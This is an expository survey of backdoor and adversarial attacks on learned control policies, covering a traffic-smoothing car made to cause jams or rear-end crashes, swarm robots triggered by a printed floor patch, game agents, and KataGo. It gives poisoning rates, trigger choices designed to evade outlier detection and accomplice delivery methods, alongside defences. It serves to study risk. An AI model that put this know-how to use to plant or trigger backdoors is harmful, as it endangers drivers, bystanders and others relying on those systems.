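Traffic jams can form on a road with no obstacle. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the traffic. A single well-controlled car can damp this wave. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports a physical experiment with 22 cars on a circular track, only one of which was controlled for this purpose. A trained driver kept hold of that car's steering wheel throughout.

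Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted a backdoor in a learned version of such a controller. They simulated a 230-metre track with 21 vehicles, one of them controlled by the policy. Without the trigger, the policy removed the waves in about 50 seconds and brought the traffic to a steady 3.8 metres per second (14 km/h). The attacker retrains a clean controller on 80,000 examples of its own normal decisions and 800 false ones, so about 1% of the data is poisoned, and then supplies the finished controller.

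The trigger is a combination of the controlled car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. An accomplice in the car in front can produce this combination by slowing down. In the jam attack, the first trigger made the controlled car brake at 2.1 m/s², although a clean controller in the same state would have accelerated slightly. About five seconds later, a second combination made it speed up again. The human-style drivers behind it overreacted, and within 20 seconds the waves had returned and some cars had stopped.

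The sabotage is modest because stop-and-go waves had already formed on the track before the controller was switched on, so the attack mostly removed the benefit of the smoothing car. An attacker might still find it useful, because the jam spreads backwards, away from the accomplice, which makes the cause hard to trace.

The other attack caused a crash. Wang and colleagues call it an insurance attack, because in many countries the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision, and the accomplice in front could claim damages. The accomplice slowed to about 2.2 m/s, and the backdoored car, which should have braked, accelerated into it. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. In one of them the controlled car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 metres behind a car doing 2.23 m/s, and accelerated at 0.78 m/s². If the car in front held its speed, the gap closed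 after a time $t$ given by

$$(3.99-2.23)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.78)\,t^2 = 2.17,$$

which is about one second and agrees with the simulation. A clean controller in the same position braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided the crash. In normal operation the two controllers were nearly identical, with average total rewards of 468.2 and 469.2.

The researchers also tested a two-lane track with 21 vehicles in each lane. The backdoored car crashed there while accelerating at only 0.09 m/s². It was already closing a gap of 2.08 metres at about 2 m/s, so it would have hit the car in front even at a constant speed. The backdoor mainly prevented braking. A failure to brake may be easier to train into a policy than an elaborate manoeuvre, and would be easier to mistake for an ordinary failure to react.

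Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker needs no more false examples for a complicated traffic system than for a simple one. To support this, they derive the number of samples $N$ that describes the trigger accurately, to within an average error of $\epsilon/2$ for a quantity that varies over a range $w$:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{4\sqrt{\pi}\,w}{\epsilon}\right)^5.$$

This formula doesn't include the complexity of the traffic, but it covers only how well the samples describe the trigger. A network also has to learn to tell triggered states from all the others. The bound is too loose to guide an attacker. With $\epsilon$ at a tenth of the range, the bound is about 1.8 billion samples, but the attack worked with 800.

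Wang and colleagues picked trigger values well within the spread of normal data so that a search for outliers would miss the false examples. This choice also makes accidental crashes more likely. The crash trigger amounts to following a slowing car at walking to jogging pace, just over two metres behind it, which drivers in real queues do all the time. On the simulated track, the smoothing controller kept the cars evenly spaced, so this rarely happened unless the accomplice caused it. A car with the same backdoor would probably crash within days in city traffic.

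### From one crash to a blocked road

The most likely result of a behaviour trigger is a single collision involving the car that observed the trigger. In the insurance attack above, the cars met with a speed difference of about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), which would mainly damage bumpers rather than injure people. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed difference, so the same failure at a difference of 25 m/s would release about 100 times as much energy. A sudden left turn could be worse if it took the car into oncoming traffic.

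Insurance fraud gives an attacker a financial motive. An accomplice who slows down in front of a clean controller gets no crash, because the controller brakes in time, but a backdoor could make the car hit the accomplice. Each crash would pay only a little, though, and an insurer might notice that the same model of car kept hitting the same people. The money seems too little to justify the effort of tampering with a developer's training.

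On the single-lane track, the crash brought all 21 vehicles to a halt because they could not get around it. On the two-lane track, one lane stopped and stop-and-go waves formed in the other. Real drivers can often turn off or change lanes, so a single crash would usually cause only a local delay. But in places such as tunnels, bridges and narrow streets, a stopped car can hold up everyone behind it, including ambulances.

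Blocking a whole city is a different matter. A physics study gives a rough scale, although it is only an analogy, as it deals with hacked cars and not with backdoored policies. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, imagined that an attacker disables many connected cars at the same moment and leaves them where they stand. A road is blocked when stopped cars in all its lanes are close enough together that nobody can weave between them. For a road of length $L$ with $\ell$ lanes and $\rho_H$ disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, the probability is

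$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho_H)^{\ell}}.$$

The distance $s$ is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. One disabled car is enough to block a single-lane road. On one kilometre of a two-lane road, the chance of a complete blockage is about 3% with one disabled car per lane, 22% with three per lane, and more than 60% with six per lane. The chance rises quickly because each additional car can block the road together with any stopped car in the next lane.

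When applied to a street map of Manhattan, the formula gave a tipping point of about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. Beyond that, the street network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations dropped sharply. Reaching that density would require disabling about 30% of all the cars on the streets in moderately heavy traffic. With 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of street segments in the city stayed open, although in one simulation over 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park were blocked. For comparison, New York City has had at most about 30 accidents at once, according to accident records.

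Accomplices using a behaviour trigger could stop far fewer cars than this. Two drivers who set off one car every ten minutes would stop six in an hour, and tow trucks could clear the first before the drivers reached the last. The drivers could block a street faster by parking across it. The Manhattan figures are relevant only if thousands of cars fail together, which would require a trigger that reaches them all.

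### Failures shared by a fleet

A fleet that runs one policy is vulnerable as a whole, but a behaviour trigger sets off only the cars that observe it. The number within range is easy to estimate. If a share $p$ of all cars run the policy, traffic has a density of $\rho$ cars per kilometre in each of $\ell$ lanes, and a car can detect others up to a distance $r$ away, then an accomplice is within range of about

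$$N = 2r\,\ell\,\rho\,p$$

vulnerable cars. Take three lanes, 20 cars per kilometre in each, a range of 50 metres as in MetaDrive, and a policy that runs in one car out of ten. The result is 0.6, or less than one car on average. Most triggers also require the accomplices to be in a particular position relative to the victim, which reduces the number further. Dense robotaxi traffic outside a station or stadium would raise it, and a pair of accomplices there might set off several cars within a few minutes.

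If many neighbouring cars ran the same backdoored policy, an attacker could try to design the backdoor so that one car's sudden braking helps trigger sudden braking in the car behind. One of Chen and colleagues' triggers includes a car that brakes suddenly, and one of their target actions is sudden braking. A chain reaction is still speculation, since they tested one victim at a time, and it would require a far higher share of identical cars than most roads have today.

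A trigger that arises from traffic conditions, without an accomplice, could reach many more cars. Wang and colleagues' triggers are ordinary enough that a fleet might meet them in hundreds of places during the same rush hour, causing a common-mode failure. The attacker would have little control over when and where this happened, and the failures would begin as soon as the policy went into service, exposing the backdoor almost immediately. A rare trigger would keep the backdoor hidden for longer but affect only a few cars at a time.

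An attacker who could send a command to every car at once would not face this trade-off, but would be hacking the fleet's communications and would not need a backdoor in the driving policy. Vivek and colleagues estimate the effect of such an attack from New York's vehicle register, in which the four largest manufacturers each account for about 10% of vehicles. They put the chance of citywide disruption above 40% if every car from one of these manufacturers stopped during rush hour, and above 95% if every car from two of them did. They suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks, so that one intrusion cannot reach them all. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, losing any one would carry less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city's street network.

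Fleet operators could run two or more policies that they had trained separately, with different data and tools, so that a backdoor in one would not affect the others. This would cost more, and each policy would need its own safety testing. The protection would fail if the policies shared a poisoned dataset or simulator.

The largest disruption might come from the discovery of a backdoor. An operator who confirmed one after a few crashes would have good reason to withdraw every car running the policy, because nobody could predict which car would meet the trigger next. Stopping the cars where they were would turn them into obstacles, like the disabled cars in the Manhattan study. Returning them to a depot would avoid this, but the suspect policy would control them for a little longer unless people took over. The cars would then stay out of service until the developer had a policy it could trust,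 which could mean retraining from data and code it had rechecked from scratch.

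## Robot and drone swarms: exposure, experiments and likely consequences

Robots in a swarm depend on each other far more than cars on a road do, so a backdoor in one robot could mislead the rest, as BLAST did in StarCraft. But the attack requires robots that choose their own movements with a learned policy, and most current fleets probably don't use one.

### What fleets and swarms run on

Warehouse fleets mostly rely on central planning. Software with a map of the whole floor assigns jobs, plans routes and keeps two robots from claiming the same space. Each robot follows its route and stops if something blocks it. An operator could add learning to the planner, for instance to predict congestion. A backdoor in the planner could be triggered through the data it already receives, which includes every order and every robot's position, so no robot would need to see the trigger. A customer might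 be able to supply the trigger through a pattern of orders, much as in the job-scheduling experiment by Yu, Liu and colleagues. This is an inference, and no published test on warehouse software supports it.

Designers of drone light shows normally compute each drone's flight path before take-off, and the drones follow those paths. There is usually no learned policy to attack, so a saboteur would do better to alter the flight plan.

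Exposure is hardest to judge for military drone groups. The word "swarm" can mean that one operator sends routes to several aircraft, that the aircraft hold a formation by fixed rules, or that they divide up a task among themselves. Manufacturers and armed forces seldom publish enough detail to tell which, and a claim that a drone uses AI may refer only to image recognition. It is therefore unclear whether any armed force relies on a team policy trained with MARL.

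Researchers have tested learned policies for groups of robots outside simulation, but only on a small scale, far from a fleet that works unattended every day. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) reports flights by five drones using the same policy. They flew indoors and then outdoors, in wind and changing light, around pillars, a display tower and a short stretch of forest, without colliding. *AT-Drone* (2025), a benchmark for drones that chase a target alongside unfamiliar teammates, includes flights with palm-sized Crazyflie drones, but its developers call their real-world system relatively simple. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the robots moved around a walled arena of 2 by 4 metres, with a hardware layer to prevent damage.

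### Copies, sensors, radios and captured units

Units in a swarm often run copies of one policy, so they share any backdoor in it. In a dense swarm, dozens of units might see one intruding drone at once, which could trigger the backdoor in all of them. The risk of such a common-mode failure is higher than in ordinary traffic, where few cars near an accomplice would run the same policy.

Drones that coordinate without messages, like the five in the flight tests, have to react to what they sense around them, so any intruder within view can influence them without breaking into a network.

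Units can share what they detect by radio, and Rudzītis and Chiumento point out that unreliable communication hinders drone swarms trained by MARL. A backdoor could use a particular message as its trigger, or cause an affected unit to send misleading messages. Encryption would keep outsiders off the network but would not stop misleading messages from a genuine member.

An attacker can also buy a unit, or capture one that has crashed. If they have already planted a backdoor, they can use the unit to rehearse the trigger on real hardware. If they haven't, they can still search the policy for ordinary weaknesses, but having one unit does not put a backdoor in the others. The developer's opponents and independent testers can examine units too, so a backdoor in a widely sold product is more likely to be discovered.

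Some swarms learn from human demonstrations, which gives an attacker another way to plant a backdoor. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* used five demonstrations for each set of training runs, so a dishonest demonstrator who contributed just one would control a fifth of the data. The researchers made the demonstrations themselves and refined them until satisfied with how the swarm performed, so they would have noticed a crude backdoor attempt.

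### A printed patch and one robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, planted a backdoor in a TurtleBot3 that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The 83.5% success rate given earlier for the printed floor patch comes from the same study, which also appeared under the title *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*.

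The policy received an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. The attacker could cover about 3.6% of the image with a patch but could not change the distance readings.

The attack, called DGBA (diffusion-guided backdoor attack), starts from a clean policy and continues its training. In each batch of 2,048 steps, it selects the 5% with the largest absolute advantage,

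$$|A_t| = |\hat{R}_t - V(o_t)|,$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the estimated return and $V(o_t)$ is what the critic expected. These steps influence the policy most. The attack pastes a patch into each of those 102 images and trains the robot to respond with a chosen command, which in different tests was to turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, produces a slightly different patch each time. The program also varies each patch's size, brightness and contrast, and sometimes covers part of it. All this added four to five hours of training on one graphics card.

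The table shows what happened on the real robot when the researchers removed parts of the method or poisoned more steps.

| Version of the attack | Target behaviour with patch | Normal task completed without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% poisoned | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| No variation in size or lighting | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| Poisoned steps chosen at random | 51.6% | 90.2% |
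| Full method, 10% poisoned | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Full method, 15% poisoned | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Using a fixed patch halved the success rate. The full method succeeded in 76.3% of trials against a policy trained with TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO.

One version of the paper attributes the difficulty to the robot's safety controller, which limits speed, smooths commands and brakes before a collision, and so weakens the malicious behaviour. The other attributes it to the varying laser readings. The comparisons in the table don't show which explanation is right, because none of them switches off either the safety controller or the scanner. If the controller is the main obstacle, developers could protect swarms by making it stricter. If the varying readings are, robots with more types of sensor would be harder to attack through any one of them.

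Huang and colleagues tested one robot among stationary obstacles, so their results do not directly show how an attack would affect teamwork. However, every robot that drives past a patch on the floor would be exposed to it. If an attacker needed only one of three robots to respond, and each did so independently 83.5% of the time, the attack would succeed more than 99% of the time. In practice, the responses would not be independent, since poor lighting could hide the patch from all three.

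The physical test of Daze came slightly closer to a multi-robot system, with two TurtleBots at a crossing. Rathbun and colleagues hung a plus-shaped piece of foam from the ceiling as the trigger. In one run, the backdoored robot began to stop for the other robot, but then detected the foam, drove on and hit the other robot. However, the other robot followed a fixed programme. The researchers had also made the simulated room and the real one nearly identical, which makes a backdoor more likely to carry over from simulation to a real robot.

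### A hostile teammate among ten robots

The experiment in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* used a real swarm but no backdoor. Ten small e-puck2 robots, trained in simulation with MAPPO to gather in one place, started at random positions in an indoor arena. The researchers replaced one robot's policy with a hostile one trained to keep the robots as far apart as possible.

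The hostile robot had to learn which of its movements would change what the others did. A natural measure is the mutual information between its action $a_k$ and the next action $\hat{a}_i$ of teammate $i$:

$$I = H(\hat{a}_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}_{-k}) - H(\hat{a}_i \mid s, a_k, \mathbf{a}_{-k}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-k}$ stands for the other robots' current actions, and the entropy $H$ measures how hard an action is to predict. The hostile robot can score well on this measure without influencing anyone, because it can lower the second term by choosing actions that help to predict its teammates' actions. This is easier than changing the teammates' behavior, since their policies are fixed, so a robot rewarded for $I$ tends to conform to the group.

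The attack therefore drops the second term and measures only the hostile robot's influence on its teammates. It also uses a second learning program during training to propose the action for each teammate that would be worst for the team. The hostile robot earns extra reward when its teammates' predicted responses move towards these actions. After training, the robot acts without the second program. The attacker does not need the teammates' observations or network weights, but does need a simulator to practise against their policies.

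The researchers ran each attack method ten times on the real robots. The new method scored significantly higher than the other four on a measure based on the distances between robots, beating the best of them by 5.43 points on average. With the new method, the hostile robot lured one robot away from the group to join it, whereas with the others it drove away and the remaining robots gathered as usual.

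The damage was modest, since the photographs show most of the swarm still gathering. The task was also forgiving, because it had no deadline and no enemy to exploit the gap. Still, the experiment showed that a teammate's movements alone can mislead a learned policy on a real robot. BLAST relies on the same effect.

Neither this experiment nor DGBA involved a backdoored swarm in the field, and no newer published test appears to either. Such a test would need several physical robots running a learned team policy, a backdoor in at least one of them, and a trigger that works despite noisy sensors. It would also need a comparison with a robot that switches off, because a swarm may cope with that quite easily.

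### Why a dead robot may be less harmful than a working one

Swarm engineers often describe swarms as robust because no single robot is essential. Good evidence supports this when robots fail completely. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), real robots reorganised themselves after several failed permanently, and could replace even the "brain", the robot coordinating the others. A simulated swarm of 65 robots also recovered from heavy losses.

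*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports similar results for a learned policy, which reassigned roles in foraging, formation and search-and-rescue tasks when some robots dropped out. However, the failed robots in these tests stopped moving and took no further part in the work, whereas a backdoored robot might keep moving and its teammates might keep relying on it. The paper describes the tests as representative and not as a guarantee for the worst case.

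Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined this problem for a swarm that moves towards a beacon and surrounds it. They considered how six faults in a robot would affect five group behaviours. Only 6 of the 30 combinations were serious, and in all of them a robot stopped moving or turned on the spot while its radio still worked. The other robots stayed connected to it, so it could hold back the whole swarm. A complete loss of power was the least serious fault, because the robot became an ordinary obstacle.

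They also give a simple reliability formula. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and $p_6$ the chance that it fails completely. If one anchor is enough to stop the swarm, but dead robots stop it only when all $N$ are dead, then the chance that the swarm keeps working is

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N.$$

With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, the best size is three or four robots. At 100 robots, $R$ falls to about 90%, because every added robot is another possible anchor. The formula is too pessimistic, since a swarm can sometimes pull free. Winfield and Nembrini also warn against taking the optimum size too seriously.

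Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-puck robots. Each robot kept close to the others by turning towards their flashing infrared lights. A robot with dead motors still flashed, so its neighbours kept turning back to it. The table gives the time the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, averaged over ten runs of each case.

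| Failure | Time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 s, with complete breakdown in 4 of 10 runs |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the variation between runs, while one partly working robot delayed it by about nine minutes. With two partly working robots, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind even in the runs where the rest got away.

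Larger swarms did not escape the problem in Bjerknes and Winfield's model. A swarm of $N$ robots has a diameter proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ and moves at a speed proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the time to move half its diameter past a failed robot is

$$t_s = \frac{D\sqrt{N}}{2C/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{D}{2C}\,N,$$

where $D$ and $C$ are constants for the particular swarm. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives about 88 seconds per robot, or almost an hour for a swarm of 40. If each robot breaks down once every eight hours on average, four or five more would fail in that hour. The model assumes that a swarm can bear failures in 10% of its robots, which is four out of 40, and it puts the chance of success at about 50%. It extrapolates from ten robots, so the exact figure means little. But an attacker would not have to wait for breakdowns, and could try to trigger four robots at once.

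DGBA's "stop" command would produce this kind of failure, because it halts the robot without switching off its sensors or signals. An attacker might therefore not need BLAST's elaborate training to delay a swarm. These robots followed hand-written rules that drew them towards any working neighbour, so it is unknown whether robots using a learned policy would be delayed in the same way.

The effects of robot faults also depend on circumstances in other tasks. In the simulated digging swarm of *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023), robots with worn tools got in the way of others trying to reach the soil. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that robots stuck in a corridor blocked the rest, while robots that failed elsewhere reduced congestion and let the others move faster. The swarms coped well unless too few working robots remained or the others depended on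 a failed one.

### Robots that act against the swarm

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty unit may do anything, including whatever would harm the system most. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) contrasts this with a crash, after which a robot never acts again. A Byzantine robot can also stand still, so any method that tolerates Byzantine robots also tolerates crashed ones. A backdoored robot fits the Byzantine model once its trigger appears, although it can do only what it learned in training.

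Other robots may be unable to tell an attack from an accident. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) gives the example of a robot that sends false readings because its sensor is dirty, which looks the same as one that does so on purpose. The paper's reputation system lets faulty robots keep taking part and regain trust if they recover. This is sensible for a dirty sensor, but a backdoored robot would behave well for long periods, so it could enter each attack with a good reputation and rebuild it afterwards.

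Methods for tolerating Byzantine robots also work only up to a maximum number of them. Such a limit is reasonable when faults are independent or when an attacker has to take over robots one by one. But if every robot runs the same backdoored policy, a single trigger could push the swarm past the limit at once. Winfield and Nembrini's claim that a swarm has no common point of failure has the same weakness. They analysed random faults in individual robots, and described design errors that affect the whole swarm as much harder to analyse.

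### Likely consequences

In warehouses and on farms, an attack would most likely cause a delay that ends soon after the attack stops, as in the Pursuit game that Fang and colleagues used to test BLAST.

Lost coverage could be more serious because it is harder to notice. Suppose ten drones search for a missing person, each covering a tenth of the area. If one crashes and the failure is detected, the other nine can cover the whole area in about 11% more time. But if a backdoor makes one drone fly over its section without searching properly and report it as clear, nobody will go back. The search will finish on time, with a 10% chance that the person was in the section it missed. Rescuers could reduce this risk by sending a different type of drone over the same ground.

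A broken formation can lead to collisions. If one of two drones flying 2 metres apart turns towards the other at 5 metres per second, they meet in 0.4 seconds. A clean drone making ten decisions per second has four chances to react. A drone with a learned policy may avoid the first drone by moving towards a third, so the disturbance could spread through a tight formation. Drones on fixed flight paths would not follow a stray neighbour, though they might also fail to avoid it.

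The danger to people depends mostly on weight, speed and height. The TurtleBot3 in the DGBA tests weighed about a kilogram and had a top speed of 0.22 metres per second, so it would do no harm if it hit someone's foot. Ignoring air resistance, a 1.5-kilogram drone that falls 30 metres lands with about 440 joules, which could kill someone. Many warehouses keep people out of the areas where robots move fast, but delivery drones and farm machines work in places that are harder to fence off.

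A swarm can also fail its mission without any accident, by moving towards the wrong place, arriving late or losing too many members to do its job. An attacker could want this outcome in a military operation, and commanders might blame it on bad weather or jamming.

In armed systems, the worst outcome is an attack on the wrong target, such as civilians or friendly forces. None of the experiments here involved weapons or the choice of targets, so this is speculation. This outcome would require a learned policy that selects targets or strongly influences their selection. If a person has to approve each attack, the backdoor would also have to mislead that person, for example by steering the drones so that they show only part of the scene. A backdoor that made drones ignore vehicles bearing a certain pattern might be more useful to an enemy, because it would protect those vehicles and each failure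 to attack would look like an ordinary missed detection.

States have stronger reasons and more means than most attackers to tamper with a military supplier. Unlike an attacker on a public road, however, they may get no chance to check that the trigger still works if the targeted armed forces change their policies, tactics or equipment before a war starts.

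## Online games: exposure, experiments and likely consequences

In an online game, an attacker can check whether a trigger still works by playing another match. This only helps if the game contains a learned agent, and few released games do.

### Learned agents in released games

The best-known AI players trained by machine learning are DeepMind's AlphaStar, for StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, for the team game Dota 2. Both were research projects built to beat professionals. Game studios usually want characters that behave like people. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) says the industry has rarely used reinforcement learning to make such characters, and lists Naruto Mobile, Arena Breakout and the racing agent GT Sophy among the exceptions.

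Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that GT Sophy has been a permanent opponent in Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023. It can now drive more than 500 cars, and version 3.0 came out in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. The original agent's inputs included the positions, velocities and accelerations of the other cars, so a player's driving affected those inputs.

Sestini and colleagues trained a network to position the goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25, and EA adopted the method for the next game in the series. Hand-written code still handles the rest of the goalkeeper's behaviour. The network's 110 inputs include the positions and velocities of the five opponents nearest the goal, and the person playing the attacking side usually controls one of them. The network appears to have no memory of earlier moments, so a trigger would have to be an arrangement of players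 at one instant.

It is less clear whether any released team-battle game uses learned teams as regular opponents. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) lists the team-battle game Honor of Kings among those in which learned systems have become superhuman, but that describes research results.

Ma and Wang's own agent plays the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds against seven opponents on the live ranked ladder. Its rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000, with a person pressing the keys it chose. This too is a research project, not a feature of the game. The training opponents drew their cards from a library that the system adjusted to match the players it had met, so strangers on the ladder slightly influenced training. Playing against the agent on the ladder would be a poor way to plant a backdoor, because the training opponents do not react to the agent's moves and so can't reward one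 particular response the way SCAB's training partners do.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a learned agent that played on the strategy game's public one-on-one ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings.

Large studios are hard to attack through outside suppliers. EA, for example, trains its goalkeeper in the game itself, calculates the rewards in-house and takes the starting data from its own hand-written goalkeeper. An insider or a corrupted code library would be a more likely source of a backdoor. Independent researchers often have to rebuild a game as a fast simulator, which others may then download. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and every square matched the real game on every turn. A simulator that inserted triggers at random, as Daze does, would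 fail this check unless it could detect the test and behave normally.

### Why games make triggers easy to deliver

Without any special access, a player can control a car, a footballer or an army that the agent has to watch. Even an opponent the agent can't see may be able to deliver a trigger. In Generals.io, most of the map is hidden, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army. Straka and colleagues' policy receives the opponent's totals for the last 512 turns, more than four minutes of play. An attacker could in principle hide a slow trigger in the order and timing of their conquests, although nobody has tested this.

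An attacker can also easily test a trigger many times in an online game, whereas a driver rehearsing one on the road would risk an accident each time. One person played the Generals.io agent 256 times over slightly more than two months and won 67 games. The researchers used the same policy throughout, so anything this player learned about it stayed useful.

A loss seldom arouses suspicion, because even a very strong agent loses sometimes. The Generals.io agent lost 201 of its 1,147 rated games. If it had the same chance of losing each game, the standard deviation of that total would be

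$$\sqrt{1{,}147 \times 0.175 \times 0.825} \approx 13,$$

so ten extra defeats would be hard to notice. They would stand out more in one opponent's record. For a player who normally wins 26% of games, the chance of winning any given ten in a row is less than two in a million. A careful attacker would use the trigger rarely, or spread the wins over several accounts.

Odd behaviour is not always a sign of tampering. A week before an exhibition race in 2021, Sony AI found that GT Sophy had learned through ordinary training to crash into opponents. A player rammed by a backdoored car would probably assume that its behaviour also came from ordinary training.

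A player would probably need software to perform a trigger as precise as BLAST's, and anti-cheat systems look for such software. The main trigger in *BACKDOORL* is standing still, which a player can do without software.

### What an attacker could gain

Ranking manipulation has the clearest counterpart in ordinary cheating. Enthusiasts trained a bot called Nexto to play Rocket League, a game of football with cars. *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League* reports that Nexto learned from about 250,000 hours of simulated play against itself and that its developers rated it as good as the top 1% of players. People began using it to cheat in ranked matches in late 2022. PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace* reports that the game's studio, Psyonix, responded with a wave of bans. Bots remain a problem, and Insider Gaming reports a professional player's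 complaint about them and about cheats who win automatically by flooding opponents' internet connections until they disconnect.

A backdoor could produce the same kind of unearned win, but only against someone who relies on a learned policy. The goalkeeper in a football game is the most obvious target. If the same network positions both goalkeepers in a match between two people, a player who knows the trigger can score easily while the other can't. The backdoor would also be in every copy of the game.

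Cheaters who use a downloaded bot could themselves be victims. Whoever trained the bot could plant a backdoor in it and then beat everyone who used it, and a developer might even do this to spoil cheating. There is no sign that Nexto contained a backdoor. As a simpler precaution, its developers planned not to distribute its successor outside their core group.

An attacker could use a backdoor to fix a match for a bet or a prize only if a learned agent played in a match with money on it. The published accounts of GT Sophy, the goalkeeper and the two ladder agents don't suggest that any of them does. The motive is plausible, since people have financial reasons to fix matches between human players, but no documented case involves a backdoored agent.

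An attacker could also sell the trigger, or use it to raise an account's ranking and sell the account. Account selling is already common enough that Players' *Rocket League Introduces Easy Anti-Cheat on PC* lists it among the abuses the developers want to stop. A trigger is harder to keep selling, because anyone who watches a buyer use it can copy the moves. Generals.io publishes a record of every game, so a buyer's opponents could study how they lost. Each sale also raises the chance that the developer will find out.

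### Beating KataGo without access to its training

An attacker may be able to get similar results without planting a backdoor. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. It also searches possible continuations before each move, and it plays better with more "visits" in this search.

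In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could therefore run the network on any position, but they couldn't read its weights or influence its training.

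The researchers' earliest successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary tricked KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search and 95.7% with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than the best humans. Against the version without the extra rule, it still won 72% of games at 10 million visits per move.

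Neither adversary plays Go well in general, and amateurs can beat both. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, so the weakness almost certainly came from something the programs share rather than from tampering.

An adversarial policy therefore requires less access than a backdoor, but the attacker has to accept whatever weakness the search finds, and other people can find it too. The search can also take a lot of compute. KataGo's own training used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and the ring adversary used just under 14% of that.

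KataGo was also unusually convenient to attack. Its developer publishes every stage of its training, so the adversary could practise on weak versions before facing the strongest. Commercial studios are less open, but EA's goalkeeper has to run on the player's machine, so customers have a copy of the network. An attacker who managed to extract it could search it for weaknesses without alerting EA.

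### Attempts to harden KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small areas of the board at a time, with a vision transformer trained from scratch. The table shows how often new adversaries beat each kind of defended program.

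| Defended program | New adversary's method | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attack | 512 | 81% |
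| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attack on the nine-round version won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 search visits. But search takes time, and the goalkeeper network has only 200 microseconds for each decision, so longer search cannot always protect a game character.

Training against a known attack was effective and took fairly little computing. The nine-round version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had practised against, but it failed against variations that a human would handle about as easily as the originals. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

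These results suggest that repairing a discovered backdoor could be easier than removing a natural weakness, because a developer who knows the trigger has a fixed target. Retraining with clean data and code should also remove a backdoor, whereas retraining KataGo from scratch by the same method might well produce the ring weakness again. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge. Driving policies trained by self-play could have similar weaknesses, although the Go experiments can't show how serious they would be.

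### Why the harm is usually limited

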